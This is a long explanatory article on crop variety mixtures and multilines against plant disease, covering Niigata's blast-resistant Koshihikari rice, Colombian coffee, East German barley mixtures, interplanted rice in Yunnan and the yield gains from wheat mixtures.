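Niigata plans changes to its blend in advance and uses its surveys to check that the next blend is still safe. The prefecture has to choose a blend at least two years ahead because it mixes about 20 tonnes of seed a year, which growers must multiply before there is enough for ordinary farms. Borlaug's version, in which breeders change the blend after a survey finds a dangerous race, would have been too slow. Niigata could keep large stocks of every line in case of trouble, but they would need regular replacement because seed loses its ability to germinate. Races that could attack resistant lines became common in a few places from 2008, then grew rare after the prefecture withdrew those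 lines.

Blast has been much less common since the switch. Ishikawa and colleagues report that leaf blast occurred on an average of 46% of the rice area in 1995–2004 and 9.5% in 2005–2019, while panicle blast fell from 53% to 9.6%. Blast declined even though the area treated with fungicide against it fell to about a third of its 2004 level. At Ishizaki's estimate of 1,600 yen for treating a tenth of a hectare, this reduction in treatment would save roughly a billion yen a year.

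The multiline probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Ishikawa's thesis compares the area with blast before and after 2005 in Niigata and the five prefectures around it. The area fell by just over 80% in Niigata, by between 14% and 70% in four of its neighbours, and by more than 90% in the fifth, Toyama. Toyama grows its own Koshihikari multiline on only about 300 hectares, so something else must have reduced blast there. Still, blast fell more in Niigata than in most of its neighbours while the prefecture cut its fungicide use by two thirds, which is hard to explain without the multiline.

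The switch was also incomplete at first. In 2007 Ishikawa noticed unusually diseased fields in Yuzawa, a town with frequent blast, and tested plants from 71 fields. Ordinary Koshihikari was growing in 28% of them, and a mixture of ordinary Koshihikari and the multiline in another 6%.

In some ways, winning over consumers was harder than controlling the fungus. The prefecture organised tastings in Tokyo, Osaka and Nagoya and advertised in newspapers, but critics said that shoppers still did not understand the change. Kasaneyama reports that bags of milled rice are labelled only "Koshihikari", because inspectors cannot tell the multiline from the original by eye. Officials, farmers and traders considered adding "BL" to the label, but worried that people would take it for genetically modified rice or a cheap blend. They decided that better public information had to come first, and introduced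 a logo for Niigata's Koshihikari in 2009. The resistance genes had one commercial advantage, which was that they allow a DNA test to distinguish the multiline from Koshihikari grown elsewhere. This helps buyers detect rice falsely sold as Niigata's.

The programme is still running. Ishikawa, Hori and colleagues (2023) report in *Verification of durability of true resistance to rice blast in Koshihikari multiline* that the multiline had controlled blast for 18 years on 68,000 to 94,000 hectares. In July 2026 the official pest forecast from Niigata Prefecture (2026) still rated its control of blast as high.

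### Composite coffee varieties in Colombia

Colombia's coffee research centre, Cenicafé, used a looser version of the method against leaf rust. It crossed Caturra, a short, productive coffee, with the Timor Hybrid, a natural cross between arabica and robusta coffee that carries several resistance genes. The breeders then selected many good lines from the cross and mixed their seed to make a composite variety, instead of backcrossing to Caturra until the offspring were almost identical to it. The trees look similar, but they differ in more than their resistance genes.

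The first composite, Colombia, reached farmers shortly before leaf rust arrived in the country in 1983. Castillo followed in 2005. Many growers kept their susceptible trees until a severe epidemic began in 2008, and then replanted on a large scale. By the early 2020s, rust-resistant varieties covered more than four fifths of Colombia's roughly 840,000 hectares of coffee, and Castillo was the most widely grown.

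This is the largest use of the idea in any crop, but it is weak evidence that mixing itself protects the crop. The Timor Hybrid's genes might have protected a uniform variety nearly as well, and no national comparison can separate the effect of the genes from the effect of mixing. Coffee trees also stay in the ground for many years, so growers cannot change the blend from one season to the next as Niigata does.

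### Yesterday's yield

The main objection to multilines is that backcrossing recreates an old variety while other breeders develop better ones. If new varieties improve yield by 1% a year, a multiline that takes ten years to build will yield 9.5% less than the newest variety at release, before counting any benefit from disease control. That would cancel a gain like the 9.2% in Koizumi's trials under heavy blast. Sasanishiki BL took 18 years, so at the same rate it would be 16% behind.

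Breeders can shorten the delay by starting to backcross to a promising line before its release, or by using DNA markers to pick the seedlings that have already recovered most of the good parent's DNA. But they still have to run a separate crossing programme for each gene, and the work protects one variety, usually against one disease.

Most programmes therefore turned to simple variety mixtures, which can use the best varieties already on sale and can be changed by the farmer every year. The varieties in a mixture may also differ in their resistance to several diseases, or in how they cope with cold and drought.

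The objection is weaker when buyers want a particular variety and will pay for it. Koshihikari is the clearest case, since buyers value its taste and name, and a higher-yielding rice would not have sold for the same price. Club wheat was similar on a smaller scale, because a new wheat had to meet the same narrow quality requirements to compete with Rely. The breeders of the coffee composites avoided much of the problem by selecting new lines from a cross, so they did not have to rebuild Caturra.

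Koshihikari BL keeps the old variety's other faults, and its blast resistance does not protect the grain from heat. In the extreme heat of 2023, only 4.7% of Niigata's Koshihikari reached the top grade, compared with 94.7% of Shinnosuke, a newer heat-tolerant rice, according to JATAFF's *生産と加工の現場ニーズに応える多様な水稲優良品種の開発と普及*. By then, Koshihikari's share of the prefecture's rice planting had fallen to 63%, and Niigata had been encouraging farmers to grow a wider range of varieties.

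## Barley mixtures against powdery mildew in East Germany and Western Europe

In the 1980s, East Germany sowed most of its spring barley as variety mixtures to control powdery mildew, a windborne fungus that covers the leaves with white growth. Researchers there drew on trials in Britain and Denmark and mixed ordinary varieties, which spared them years of backcrossing.

### Field trials in Britain, Denmark and Poland

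Martin Wolfe, a plant pathologist in Cambridge, published figures in 1981 in which mixing worked about as well as spraying. Skadow and Zimmermann (1987), in *Nutzung des internationalen Erkenntnisstandes zur Entwicklung einer flexiblen Sortenmischungsstrategie*, reproduced them for East German readers. They are averages for four mixtures of three varieties each, and for the same varieties grown alone:

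| | Leaf area with mildew | Yield (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Varieties alone, unsprayed | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| Varieties alone, sprayed | 9.2% | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, unsprayed | 9.9% | 5.1 |
| Mixtures, sprayed | 4.1% | 5.2 |

Mixing and spraying each roughly halved the mildew and raised the yield by 11%. Spraying the mixtures as well added only 0.1 tonnes, so Wolfe concluded that conventional spraying against mildew did not pay in a mixture.

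In Danish trials, mixing varieties reduced mildew only when they had different sources of resistance. Welling, Lønbæk and colleagues (1983), in *Sortsblandinger af vårbyg*, compared two mixtures of four varieties at two research stations in 1981 and 1982. In one mixture, all the varieties had the same source of mildew resistance, and mixing them had no significant effect on mildew or yield. The other mixture, which combined different sources, had less mildew than the average of its components and yielded 2–5% more, but one component, Georgie, out-yielded it at both stations. Welling and colleagues thought that one variety would probably always out-yield the mixture, but that farmers would struggle to pick it in advance each year.

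Welling, Houmøller and Olsen (1985), in *Sortsblandinger af vårbyg 1983*, repeated the comparison with other varieties. At Rønhave, the station with the worse mildew, the disease covered 2.7% of the leaf area in the mixture in late June, against an average of 10.6% in its components. Without fungicide, the mixture yielded 6% more. Two sprays raised its yield by another 0.68 tonnes per hectare, which seems to contradict Wolfe, but they also added 0.85 tonnes to Jenny, which had no mildew, presumably because they controlled rust. A mixture designed to control mildew may therefore still need fungicide for other diseases.

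Denmark allowed seed companies to sell spring barley mixtures from 1979. The Danish pathologist L. Munk describes the results in *Variety Mixtures in Theory and Practice*, a booklet edited by Wolfe (1997). Each mixture had to contain at least four varieties, with at least three sources of mildew resistance between them. More than 230 trials were run between 1979 and 1991, and in the unsprayed ones the mixtures yielded 3% more on average than their components. Mixtures covered between 6% and 15% of Danish spring barley from 1980 to 1997. By the end of that period the yield gain had shrunk, probably because mlo and other resistance genes were still effective and left little mildew for mixing to control.

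Results in Poland were more uneven. *Cultivar mixtures as part of integrated protection of spring barley* (Tratwal and Bocianowski, 2017) reports trials of five varieties grown without fungicide at two sites from 2010 to 2013, alone and in all 20 possible mixtures of two or three. In 138 of the 160 comparisons between a mixture and its components, the mixture had less mildew, by as much as 65%. Yield was higher in the mixture in only about 100, and most of the gains were small.

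The Polish results also support the Danish finding about shared resistance. Two of the five varieties, Basza and Rubinek, relied on mlo. Mixtures that included both made up a fifth of the comparisons but half of the 22 that showed no reduction in mildew.

### Why East Germany chose mixtures

Spring barley covered a fairly small area in East Germany, but brewers and maltsters at home and abroad depended on it. Around 1980, according to Skadow and Zimmermann, farmers grew almost only two groups of varieties: first Trumpf and Nadja, then Lada, Grit and Gerlinde. The varieties within each group had the same resistance, and mildew overcame the resistance of both groups in quick succession. The trend in field-trial yields fell from 8.1 tonnes per hectare in 1979 to 7.4 in 1981.

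Replacing each failed variety with another had stopped working. Western fungicides were expensive, and reports from England showed that mildew could become resistant when farmers routinely used the same ones. East German researchers began testing mixtures of malting barley in 1980. A larger programme followed, involving agricultural research institutes, the national variety office, the state seed enterprise and the brewing industry. By 1984 the authorities had decided to introduce mixtures across the country.

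Farmers could choose from three mixtures at first and four from 1986, each with equal shares of its components:

| Mixture | Varieties and their mildew resistance |
|---|---|
| Ami | Dorina (Mla3 and Mla7), Femina (Mla13), Ilka (from the barley *Hordeum spiti*), Nebi (Mla12), Salome (mlo) |
| Bemi | Defra (Mla13), Dera (Mla7, Mla12 and a third gene), Nebi (Mla12), Salome (mlo) |
| Cemi | Defra (Mla13), Ilka (from *Hordeum spiti*), Nebi (Mla12), Salome (mlo) |
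| Demi | Femina (Mla13), Ilka (from *Hordeum spiti*), Maresi (Mla12 and possibly another gene), Salome (mlo) |

Defra, Dorina, Femina and Ilka were new, and their resistance was still largely intact. The programme's policy was to grow new varieties only in mixtures, in the hope that their resistance would last longer.

### How quickly the mixtures spread

Accounts of the programme differ on when farmers began planting mixtures. According to later figures from Wolfe, cited by Mundt in the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, the mixtures' share of the barley area rose gradually from zero in 1980 to 92% by 1990. Skadow and Zimmermann, writing while the programme was under way, date its general introduction to 1985. Mixtures covered 135,000 hectares that year, a third of all spring barley, and 46% of the crop in 1986. Skadow and Zimmermann expected about 60% in 1987 and three quarters in 1988.

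The figures are compatible if 1980 is only the starting point for Wolfe's comparison. The first East German trials took place that year, when farmers were not yet growing mixtures. Most of the increase therefore took about five years, not ten.

The dates matter because Wolfe's figures also show mildew falling from 50% in 1980 to 10% in 1990. If that decline was gradual, as Mundt describes it, part of it came before mixtures covered much land. The percentages are also ambiguous. Mundt calls them severity, which usually means the share of leaf area affected, whereas Wolfe calls them incidence, which usually means the share of plants or fields with any disease.

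### How much of the improvement came from mixing

Skadow and Zimmermann say the situation began to improve in 1982, when the authorities approved Salome, a variety carrying the durable resistance gene mlo. In surveys from 1978 to 1988, Fritsche found no mildew that could overcome this gene. Salome was then added to every mixture, making up a fifth of the plants in Ami and a quarter in the others.

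One such variety could lower the national average for mildew even if mixing protected no other plant. If mildew covers half the leaf area of every existing variety, and farmers replace a quarter of the crop with a variety that gets none, the average drops from 50% to 37.5%. The other new varieties would have lowered it further.

Mixing probably also made a large difference. In the British and Danish trials, mixing varieties with different resistance cut mildew by about half or more, and it may have worked even better once neighbouring fields were mixed too. But nobody can tell how much mixing contributed, because the East German programme covered the whole country and left no comparable region without mixtures. Niigata's rice multiline can at least be compared with the neighbouring prefectures.

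Barley yields also rose sharply, but Skadow and Zimmermann attribute this to favourable weather and better farming as well as to the new varieties and mixtures.

Fungicide use makes the record even harder to interpret. Wolfe writes that the programme led to a massive reduction in spraying against mildew, but gives no figures. In 1987 Skadow and Zimmermann complained that farmers increasingly sprayed both mixtures and single varieties at the first sign of disease, before mixing had had time to slow the epidemic. The official guidance did little to discourage this, because the provisional disease threshold for spraying a mixture overlapped with the one for a single variety. Spraying may well have fallen later, but in the early years it was probably part of the reason mildew was low.

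Skadow and Zimmermann were interested in a cheaper way to use fungicide, which Wolfe had tested on a mixture of three varieties. Wolfe treated a third of the seed with the fungicide ethirimol and mixed it with the rest. Each variety was then present in treated and untreated form, so the fungus was exposed to six kinds of plant instead of three. The crop yielded 4.98 tonnes per hectare, compared with 5.15 when all the seed was treated and 4.85 when none was. The yield with a third treated did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the trial is better evidence for the saving in fungicide than for any gain from extra diversity. It was also unclear how East German seed-processing plants could fit the extra step into their work.

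### Mixtures that were too alike

The East German mixtures were diverse within a field but much less so across the country. Three of the resistances (mlo, Mla12 and Mla13) occurred in all four mixtures. Cemi and Demi had two varieties in common and two that differed, yet their resistance was almost the same. A mildew race that could attack every plant in Cemi could also attack every plant in Demi, unless Maresi's possible extra gene stopped it. Bemi had a further weakness because Dera and Nebi both carried Mla12, so any race that could infect Dera could also infect Nebi.

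Planners made the problem worse by assigning mixtures to particular types of land, so that large areas had the same set of genes. Skadow and Zimmermann warned that this gave the fungus good conditions for adapting. They also pointed out that rotating such similar mixtures from year to year would not make adaptation much harder. They recommended non-overlapping combinations of resistance genes and regular changes to each mixture's composition. Wolfe later made the same criticism, but noted that the mixtures remained effective until the programme ended.

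*Recent developments in using variety mixtures to control powdery mildew of barley* (Wolfe, 1991) gives some evidence that a mixture could keep its yield advantage for years. In a long-term trial of four spring barleys and the four possible three-way mixtures, the advantage persisted even as mildew able to attack more than one component became more common.

### Malting, and the end of the programme

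East Germany could use mixtures for beer because the programme dealt with malting quality before the seed reached farmers. Wolfe explains that breeders produced only varieties of high malting quality and carefully combined ones that matched. Maltsters and brewers used the grain successfully, and much of it went to Western Europe. All four mixtures were malting barleys, and the first feed mixture was not due until 1989.

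The project stopped when Germany reunified in 1990, largely because of opposition from West German maltsters, according to the Scottish Crop Research Institute (SCRI). The mixtures' export record suggests that the grain was usable, so the maltsters probably objected at least partly to buying barley that was not a single named variety. According to Wolfe, uniform crops then returned, along with much more fungicide and too much reliance on mlo. This reversal does not isolate the effect of mixing any better than the original programme did, because the markets farmers sold into and their access to fungicides changed at the same time.

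British maltsters also had doubts, telling SCRI researchers that mixtures were too variable and their components hard to identify. The researchers replied that maltsters already accept much variation, since they sort barley by variety and average nitrogen content and ignore differences between grains. In the researchers' own work, a winter barley mixture was no more variable than its components and had better malting quality. DNA markers can also identify the varieties in a load. But one mixture is weak evidence for a whole industry, and a maltster who can easily buy a single variety has little reason to take the risk.

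Elsewhere, growers mostly used barley mixtures where malting quality mattered less. Danish farmers grew their malting barley only as single varieties. In Poland, mixtures had reached 80,000–90,000 hectares by the late 1990s, mainly as spring barley for feed, although the official recommendations also included two malting mixtures. From 1992, Switzerland paid farmers 800 francs per hectare for cereals grown without fungicides, insecticides or growth regulators. Farmers who gave up spraying had to control mildew some other way, and more of them turned to mixtures.

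## Rice mixtures against blast in Yunnan

Rice farmers in Yunnan, a province in south-west China, planted two kinds of rice in separate rows and harvested them by hand, so unlike barley growers they could keep the two grains apart. In 1998 and 1999 researchers studied such mixtures across thousands of hectares, in one of the most widely publicised tests of whether crop diversity reduces disease.

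### Sticky rice and hybrid rice

Farmers in Yunnan value glutinous rice, a sticky type that Chinese families eat at festivals. In 1999 it sold for about twice the price of ordinary hybrid rice. But the traditional glutinous varieties yield much less than hybrids, and their tall, weak stems tend to fall over (lodge). They are also very susceptible to blast, which thrives in the province's cool, wet climate. In the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, Zhu Youyong, a plant pathologist at Yunnan Agricultural University, and colleagues put the losses from blast in glutinous rice at 32%. Farmers who grew susceptible varieties sprayed fungicide three to eight times a season. Hybrid rice was shorter and suffered little from blast.

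The two kinds of rice also differed in which strains of the fungus could attack them. Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2007), in *Optimizing Cultivation Patterns for Rice Blast Control*, cite a greenhouse test in which 25 of 29 strains could infect the glutinous variety Huangkenuo, but only four could infect the hybrid Shanyou 63.

### A failed trial and a farmers' method

Yunnan Agricultural University and the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) began working together on blast in 1997. Mundt, then a visiting scientist at IRRI, suggested mixing the seed, but farmers disliked the idea. The team instead planted different varieties across a block of 15 neighbouring fields in Shiping County. Blast was severe wherever the variety was susceptible. Each field covered about 670 square metres, or 26 metres by 26, so most spores probably landed on the same variety they came from.

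In another part of the county, farmers changed the design by planting one row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, and blast fell sharply. A few farmers in the area had been doing something similar since about 1983, without a regular pattern. According to Revilla and colleagues, in the same volume, the idea came from farmers who had seen fewer pests and diseases when they grew maize among sorghum. *Feet of clay*, an account of a visit to Zhu, says instead that Zhu noticed farmers planting traditional rice in a band around their hybrid fields. In both versions, the researchers took the idea from farmers and then tested it.

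### The experiment of 1998 and 1999

In 1998 the mixtures covered all 812 hectares of rice fields in five townships of Shiping County. In 1999 the area grew to 3,342 hectares in ten townships, half of them in neighbouring Jianshui County. Farmers kept the usual spacing of the hybrid rice and added a row of glutinous rice after every four rows, though some chose every six rows in 1999. They combined two glutinous varieties, Huangkenuo and Zinuo, with two hybrids, Shanyou 63 and Shanyou 22.

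The researchers chose 15 survey sites in each county, three per township. At each site they divided a field into three plots of 100 to 450 square metres. One plot had the local mixture, one had only its glutinous variety, and one had only its hybrid variety. They then recorded the share of panicle branches that blast had killed.

*Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Fan, Mundt and colleagues, 2000) brought the experiment to international attention. The two best-known results, as given in IRRI's magazine *Rice Today*, are that blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe in the mixtures than in pure stands and that the glutinous rice yielded 89% more. Blast on the hybrids fell by between 1% and 25% in 1998 and by an average of 59% in 1999, but the hybrids had little blast even when grown alone, with less than 6% of panicle branches affected. By the second year farmers in the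 area no longer sprayed the leaves or panicles against blast.

Total yield was 0.83 to 0.92 tonnes per hectare higher in the mixtures than in hybrid rice alone, depending on the varieties.

### What the 89% means

The 89% is how much more glutinous plants yielded, on average, in a mixture than in a pure stand. It does not mean that a field produced 89% more rice, or even 89% more glutinous rice. Suppose a patch of land holds 100 glutinous plants in a pure stand but only 10 in a mixture. If each of the 10 yields 89% more, the mixture produces 19% as much glutinous rice as the pure stand, plus its hybrid rice.

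Blast control probably accounts for only part of the 89%. Revilla and colleagues report that blast usually destroys 25–40% of the yield of glutinous rice grown alone. Preventing even a 40% loss entirely would raise yield from 60% of its potential to 100%, a gain of 67%. The rest of the gain must have another cause, unless blast was unusually damaging in the pure plots. The tall glutinous plants may have received more light because their neighbours were short, an explanation that ECHOcommunity, a network for agricultural development workers, attributes to the original paper. The hybrid rice also held the glutinous plants up.

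### Why the mixtures had less blast

Dilution alone could explain most of the fall in blast on the glutinous rice. Fang and colleagues later grew the two rices in small plots, where glutinous rice made up about one stem in twelve when planted at one row to every four of the other rice. If half the spores stay on the plant that produced them and the rest land at random, each infection in the mixture produces 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/12), or 0.54, times as many new ones as in a pure stand. After five generations, or about five weeks, the glutinous rice would have 95% less blast than in a pure stand. The close match with the observed 94% is partly luck, because the share of spores that stay on the same plant is a guess and a few strains can infect both kinds of rice.

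Blast also declined on the hybrids, which dilution cannot explain because they were planted as densely in the mixtures as alone. The tall rows of glutinous rice may have blocked spores or changed conditions among the leaves. Fang and colleagues write that mixing improved light, temperature and humidity in the crop, but they rely on unpublished measurements. Blast strains from the glutinous rice would also often land on hybrid plants that they could not infect, which may have induced resistance in those plants. In an experiment that Fang and colleagues cite, exposing rice to such strains beforehand cut the share of diseased plants or leaves by 26–30%. The 1998–1999 trial could not separate these effects.

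### Why the mixtures yielded more

The mixtures had more plants per hectare than the hybrid fields, which may explain some of their higher total yield. A fairer test would have added an extra row of hybrid rice to some of the pure hybrid plots.

A trial in Sichuan, north of Yunnan, suggests that much of the gain in total yield had little to do with blast. Farmers tried interplanting on more than 3,000 hectares in 2001, during a long drought that kept blast low even on susceptible rice. Rice Today reports that the mixtures still yielded 0.5 to 1.0 tonnes per hectare more than hybrid rice alone. When a rainstorm flattened pure stands of glutinous rice, the interplanted rice stayed upright.

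A 2009 doctoral thesis, *Genetic diversity for sustainable rice blast management in China*, tested whether the two rices used light, water and nutrients better when grown together than apart. In a field experiment in Gejiu, Yunnan, this effect was marginal and hardly raised land productivity. The thesis describes preventing lodging as an important extra advantage.

Fang and colleagues also worked in Gejiu, in 2002 and 2003, and compared eight row ratios. The changes here are relative to Shanyou 63 grown alone:

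| Rows of glutinous to hybrid rice | Total yield, 2002 | Total yield, 2003 | Crop value, 2002 | Crop value, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | −25% | −25% | −5% | −6% |
| 1:2 | −13% | −8% | +0.4% | +5% |
| 1:4 | −2% | −3% | +7% | +6% |
| 1:6 | +6% | +8% | +14% | +14% |
| 1:10 | +3% | +4% | +8% | +8% |

At one row to four, the ratio most farmers used in 1998 and 1999, the mixture yielded slightly less than the hybrid alone. The hybrid lost about a tenth of its yield, and the glutinous rice did not quite make up for it. The crop was still worth more because glutinous rice sold at a higher price. One row to six gave the best yield and value in both years.

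These plots are weaker evidence on disease. In 2002, interplanting reduced leaf blast on the glutinous rice by 36% at a ratio of 1:1 and by 100% at 1:6. But each plot covered only 13.5 square metres, and the researchers laid them out in order from pure glutinous rice to pure hybrid. Plots with more hybrid rice therefore also tended to be further from the pure glutinous rice, the worst source of spores. The researchers also estimated yields from counts of panicles and grains instead of weighing the harvest.

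### Control plots inside a diversified area

Plots interfered with each other less in 1998 and 1999 than they do in small trials because mixtures covered a large area and, as Mundt points out, pure plots took up very little of the rice land. Pure glutinous rice still grew in the same fields as the surveyed mixtures, so interplanting may have looked a little less effective than it was.

The pure plots were also atypical because mixtures surrounded them, whereas ordinary glutinous fields may receive spores from other glutinous fields nearby. If the mixtures lowered the number of spores in the district, the pure plots benefited too, and the comparison missed that part of the effect.

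The experiment did not include similar townships without mixtures, so its results cannot show how much of the benefit was due to the scale of planting. The hybrids benefited more in 1999, when the area was four times as large, which is consistent with an effect of scale. But fungicide use also differed between the two years, and the weather may have too.

### How the practice spread

Zhu and colleagues report that interplanting reached 42,500 hectares in 40 counties of Yunnan in 2000. Mundt, citing Zhu, gives only 25,000 hectares for that year. Reports for 2001 range from 100,000 to 107,000 hectares, and *Feet of clay* puts the area in 2002 at more than 200,000, about a quarter of the province's rice land. Fang and colleagues state that the total for Yunnan, Sichuan, Hunan and other provinces had passed 1.5 million hectares by 2005. That figure probably adds up the areas of successive years,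 counting a field again each year it was interplanted. Nearly all these numbers come from people promoting the method.

As part of the provincial campaign, officials in one prefecture alone ran 286 training courses for more than 25,000 farmers in 2000, and local television showed clips about interplanting during breaks in popular programmes. Surveys in the 2009 thesis found that contact with advisers and farmers' opinions of the method were among the main factors in whether they adopted it.

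Farmers also had money to gain. In July 2000 Revilla and colleagues interviewed 104 farmers who interplanted and 30 who did not:

| 1999 season | Interplanting | Not interplanting |
|---|---|---|
| Fungicide sprays | 1 | 3 |
| Spending on pesticides per hectare | $10.50 | $42.92 |
| Share of rice land in glutinous rice | 19% | 6% |
| Total rice yield (tonnes per hectare) | 10.4 | 9.7 |

Interplanting took 17 more days of work per hectare, because farmers had to transplant the two rices separately and harvest the glutinous rice about two weeks after the hybrid. Revilla and colleagues valued this work at $39 and still found a net gain of about $320 per hectare. Most of the gain came from harvesting more of the expensive glutinous rice, while savings on pesticides and spraying contributed $72.

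The average farm in the survey had only 0.16 hectares of rice, so the gain was about $50 a year. That was still worth having in villages where the average income was about $200 per person. The comparison may overstate the benefit of interplanting, because early adopters may have been better managers and several of the researchers helped run the project.

The main threat to the gain was the falling price of glutinous rice. Farmers in the survey saw it drop from $487 a tonne in 1996 to $346 in 1999 as production grew. Revilla and colleagues estimated that if it fell to the price of hybrid rice, the benefit would shrink to $142 per hectare. Farmers could partly avoid this by growing another variety in the extra row. Rice Today reported that by about 2002 they had tried 26 other traditional varieties, with equally good results. Many of these tasted good but had gone out of use because of blast.

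### Later work, and attempts elsewhere

Ten other Chinese provinces had evaluated interplanting by about 2002, and Sichuan planned to extend it to nearly 70,000 hectares that year. Researchers in the Philippines began testing rice mixtures against tungro, a viral disease, and Vietnam planned trials against blast. However, ECHOcommunity notes that some of the variety combinations the Yunnan researchers tested failed to control blast, and in 2000 Zhu's team was still running experiments to find out why.

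It is unclear how much rice in Yunnan is interplanted today. The method suits small fields harvested by hand. A combine harvester would mix the two grains and cut the late-ripening glutinous rice too early, a problem that Japan's rice multilines avoid. Researchers at Yunnan Agricultural University have also looked for ways to build diversity into a single variety. He, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *Multi-genotype varieties reduce rice diseases through enhanced genetic diversity* that such varieties had less disease and performed stably in the field.

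Mixing the original pair of varieties still reduces blast. In *Rice Varieties Intercropping Induced Soil Metabolic and Microbial Recruiting* (2024), the panicle blast score of Huangkenuo was 6.36 when it grew alone and 1.97 when it grew among the hybrid Shanyou 63, a fall of 69%. Blast on the hybrid was also lower, but the difference could have been due to chance.

### The Yuanyang terraces

In the mountains of Yunnan's Yuanyang County, farmers have kept many kinds of rice without any modern programme. They have worked the flooded terraces there for at least 1,300 years, and by one estimate the county has 195 local landraces. *Coevolution with spatially structured rice landraces maintains multiple generalist lineages* reports that rice has grown there for centuries without significant outbreaks of disease, although the blast fungus is present.

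Rice on the terraces grows more as a mosaic of single-variety plots than as a mixture within each plot. *Socio-economic drivers of coexistence of landraces and modern crop varieties* (Dedeurwaerdere and Hannachi, 2019) surveyed 174 farmers in nine villages. Nine out of ten of those who grew only landraces sowed just one. But each family has small plots at the top, middle and bottom of the village's terraces, so different landraces grow close together. Farmers also swap seed and change what they sow. Of those who grew only landraces, 45% had changed their seed because of disease in the previous five years.

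This seems to conflict with the failed trial of 1997, which also put different varieties in neighbouring small fields. One difference is that a plot of a single landrace is less uniform than a plot of modern rice. Landraces may also recognise more kinds of pathogen. Ridel (2024), in *Genetic diversity*, describes a comparison of nine traditional and eleven modern rices in which immune receptor genes varied more among the traditional ones.

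In the survey, farmers who had given up this diversity reported disease problems more often. Since 2010 government advisers have promoted HongYang, a more uniform variety bred from a local landrace, and have supplied its seed free for three years. Of the 55 farmers who grew only HongYang, 42 (76%) said that disease had a moderate or greater effect on their crop, compared with 10 of the 87 (11%) who grew only landraces. This gap does not isolate the effect of uniformity, because the survey recorded farmers' opinions rather than measurements of disease, and HongYang may simply be more susceptible than most landraces.

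Many farmers chose HongYang despite the disease because it yields more and was the only rice from the upper terraces that sold in nearby towns, where people prefer its milder taste. Dedeurwaerdere and Hannachi conclude that markets and social ties influenced the choice more than growing conditions did. About half the surveyed farmers still grew only landraces, mostly to feed their own families.

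## Wheat mixtures: effects on disease and yield, and how widely they are grown

Wheat mixtures bring much smaller gains than the rice varieties planted in rows in Yunnan, but they are better suited to mechanised farming because farmers can sow the varieties as mixed seed and harvest them together. In most trials, the mixture has somewhat less disease than its components grown alone and yields a few per cent more than their average.

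### What the pooled trials show

Huang and colleagues (2012) pooled 11 papers on stripe rust and found that the disease was 28% less intense in mixtures than in pure stands, according to a summary in the European Commission's *Intercropping*. Mixing helped more where rust was severe and where the varieties differed more in how much rust they had. One field study reported a 97% reduction. Mixtures usually reduce Septoria leaf blotch, which spreads mainly by rain splash, by only 10–15%.

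*Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures* (Borg, Kiær and colleagues, 2018) selected 32 of 120 publications on wheat and found an average yield gain of 3.5% from mixtures, according to the European Commission's *Single-impact fiche* on the paper. *Cultivar mixtures* (Reiss and Drinkwater, 2018) covered more crops, though not rice, and found an average gain of 2.2% across 91 studies and over 3,600 observations. According to the Commission's *Single-impact fiche* on that paper, few of the studies reported how much their results varied, so precise trials were given no more weight than rough ones.

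Kristoffersen and colleagues (2020) found a smaller yield gain, 1.4%, in 406 Danish wheat trials from 19 years. This may be the best guide to what an ordinary farm can expect, because the data come from routine variety trials rather than experiments selected for publication. Two other reviews of wheat found gains of 2.7% and 5.4%. Across twelve major crops, the average gain is 3.8%, with crop averages ranging from zero in sorghum to 16% in rice. Individual mixtures vary far more than these averages, and some yield less than their component varieties.

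### The average variety and the best one

These gains, like the reductions in disease, are measured against the weighted average of the components grown alone, but a farmer could instead have sown the whole field with the best component.

Suppose three wheat varieties yield 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 tonnes per hectare when grown alone. Their average is 8.6, so an equal mixture that gains 3% over that average yields 8.86 tonnes, 0.14 less than the best variety. The mixture would need a gain of 4.7% to match the best variety. If the three yields were closer together, at 8.8, 8.6 and 8.4, a gain of 2.3% would be enough.

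Now suppose that each of the first three wheats is equally likely to come out on top next year. A farmer who picks one blindly gets 8.6 tonnes on average, while the mixture gives 8.86 whichever variety wins. Most farmers can do better than a blind guess. If a farmer picks the winner with probability p, and otherwise ends up with either of the other two equally often, the expected yield is

9.0p + 8.4(1 − p)

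This reaches 8.86 only when p is about 0.76, so the farmer has to choose the best variety in roughly three years out of four before a single variety does better.

Some trials have compared mixtures with a higher standard than the average yield of their components. The Danish mixtures also out-yielded the average of the four most widely grown varieties each year, which is closer to what farmers would otherwise have sown. Schmidt, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Wheat variety mixtures enhance yield stability and result in pronounced overyielding*, compared 94 mixtures with their components at three German sites over two seasons. They found gains even over the better component, especially with low inputs. These gains tended to be smaller when the components' own yields were further apart, as expected from the arithmetic above. With 94 mixtures, a few would beat their better component by chance,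 so the most promising ones need further trials.

### Steadier yields

A mixture with no gain in average yield could still be worth growing if its yield varied less. Some of that steadiness comes from simple averaging. If n varieties all vary with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two is ρ, then an equal mixture in which each performs as it does alone has a standard deviation of

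σ√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If the yields of three varieties have a correlation of 0.7, the yield of their mixture varies about 11% less than that of a single variety. But the farm's total harvest would be just as steady if the farmer sowed the same three varieties in separate fields of equal size.

Reiss and Drinkwater found that the yields of mixtures were generally more stable than those of pure stands from year to year, but not from site to site. One possible reason is that poor soil holds back every variety, so mixing varieties does little to even out differences between sites, whereas a frost or a new rust race hits some varieties harder than others. Stability between years is more useful to farmers because they farm the same land every year.

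Results from Switzerland are more mixed. Agrarforschung Schweiz's *Yield, Quality and Stability* describes trials of eight wheat varieties at three sites over three seasons, in which researchers grew each variety alone, in every possible pair, and in a mixture of all eight. When they combined yield with several measures of grain quality, the mixtures performed better than the pure stands and were more stable across years and sites. Yield alone did not differ significantly between mixtures and pure stands. Agroscope (2026), the Swiss federal agricultural research institute, recommends mixtures to keep wheat quality stable as growing conditions change.

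### With and without fungicide

Mixtures increase yield most when disease is heavy. In the wheat studies that Borg and colleagues pooled, the gain was 6.2% under heavy disease. Under light disease, where researchers had sprayed the mixtures with fungicide, it was 2.6% and could have been due to chance. In more than half of the heavy-disease studies, researchers infected the plots artificially, so 6.2% may be more than a farmer would see in a normal year. In the Danish trials, the gain was also larger in unsprayed plots (2.4%) than overall (1.4%), but the difference was smaller.

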